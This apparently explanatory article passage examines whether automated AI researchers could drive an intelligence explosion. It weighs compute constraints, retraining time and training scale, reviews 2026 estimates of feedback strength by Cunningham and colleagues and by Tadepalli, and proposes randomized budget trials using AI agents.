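Chips used for training could later supply some of the compute for running automated researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, but chips running those copies can't train the next model at the same time. The first automated researchers may also need a lot of compute to run. If an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

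### Training time, scale and new chips

A better algorithm doesn't improve the automated researchers until they run on software that uses it, and training a new frontier model can take months. If each training run takes two months, a laboratory can train at most six successive generations a year, however many ideas it has.

Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a laboratory could finish its next run in a third of the time and still use ten times the effective compute. It would give up some capability for speed. Some improvements, such as better prompts and better software for agents, need no new training run. Forethought's simulations give similar results when they include retraining.

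The scale of training could be a more serious limit. If algorithms improve mainly in ways that pay off in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a laboratory that stops growing its runs may gain little from new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

**C = min(A, T) · T**

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows, and automated researchers would run out of useful work even if experiments were free. But they point out that researchers may have found ideas that work at large scale because laboratories were scaling up. With fixed chips, AI researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs instead.

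Laboratories plan to keep buying chips, though, and holding compute fixed is mainly a way to isolate the effect of software. In the CES formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's experimental compute grew at that rate, a ceiling of 4x would rise to about 13x after a year. But if only experiments near frontier size count, and frontier training runs grew just as fast, the ceiling would stay at 4x.

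AI progress also helps pay for the chips, because better models bring in revenue. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback adds to the feedback from software, so the two together could sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. Building data centers takes time, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

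### How strong the feedback is now

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product is above 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
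- Their measure of how much capability comes from better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.
- The third quantity is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. Nobody has measured it directly.

Given the first two values, the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

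They estimate how close laboratories are by starting from February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear and possibly zero. By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best available score had risen 16 points, and its staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

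This conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's more recent best guess for all improvements to models, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the 9% is itself likely too high, because making researchers four times as productive raises research effort less than fourfold if experiments matter too. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it falls to about 5%.

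The 9% is also an average over a year and a half in which AI went from doing little research to doing a lot. At the 15% threshold, research effort has to double about every 4.6 points. Comparing laboratories' output before and after each new model would be more informative than this average.

Tadepalli's paper of October 2026 reaches a less definite answer by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a chip can do. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same chips over more tasks and gains no AI labor.

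He estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and on an assumption that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both are above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

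Because his model leaves out experimental compute, even the 49% applies only if chips for experiments aren't a constraint. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labor and compute, and with no gain in the efficiency of experiments, the efficiency returns would have to exceed 2 instead of 1, and only the upper end of his interval does. If better algorithms proportionally reduce the compute that experiments need, the threshold is about 1.

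The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in his results. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Laboratories could narrow this range by publishing how quickly the cost of running a model falls at a given level of performance.

### Giving teams random budgets

Better data on efficiency wouldn't show how well labor replaces experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories measure this directly by giving teams randomized amounts of research labor and experimental compute. Random assignment would prevent a common problem with existing data, where the best researchers and most promising projects tend to get the most chips.

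Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI agents for the labor. Doubling labor reveals little about σ, and agents also make much larger changes possible. If labor and compute have equal weights, 100 times the labor should speed up progress 10-fold under Cobb-Douglas but only twofold if the two are strong complements.

A poor result from 100 times as many agents could also come from agents repeating one another's work or choosing bad experiments. Varying compute as well, by giving some teams ten times the chips, would help separate these explanations. Under Cobb-Douglas, the extra chips multiply a team's progress by about 3.2, however many agents it has. If labor and compute are strong complements, the extra chips multiply progress by about 1.8 for a team with ordinary labor and about 9 for one with 100 times as much. If the teams with many agents gain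 little from either the extra agents or the extra chips, the agents' judgment is probably the limit.

The trial would also have to test the winning ideas in larger models. Otherwise it would show only how well labor replaces compute in improving small models, where experiments take little compute and agents already do well.
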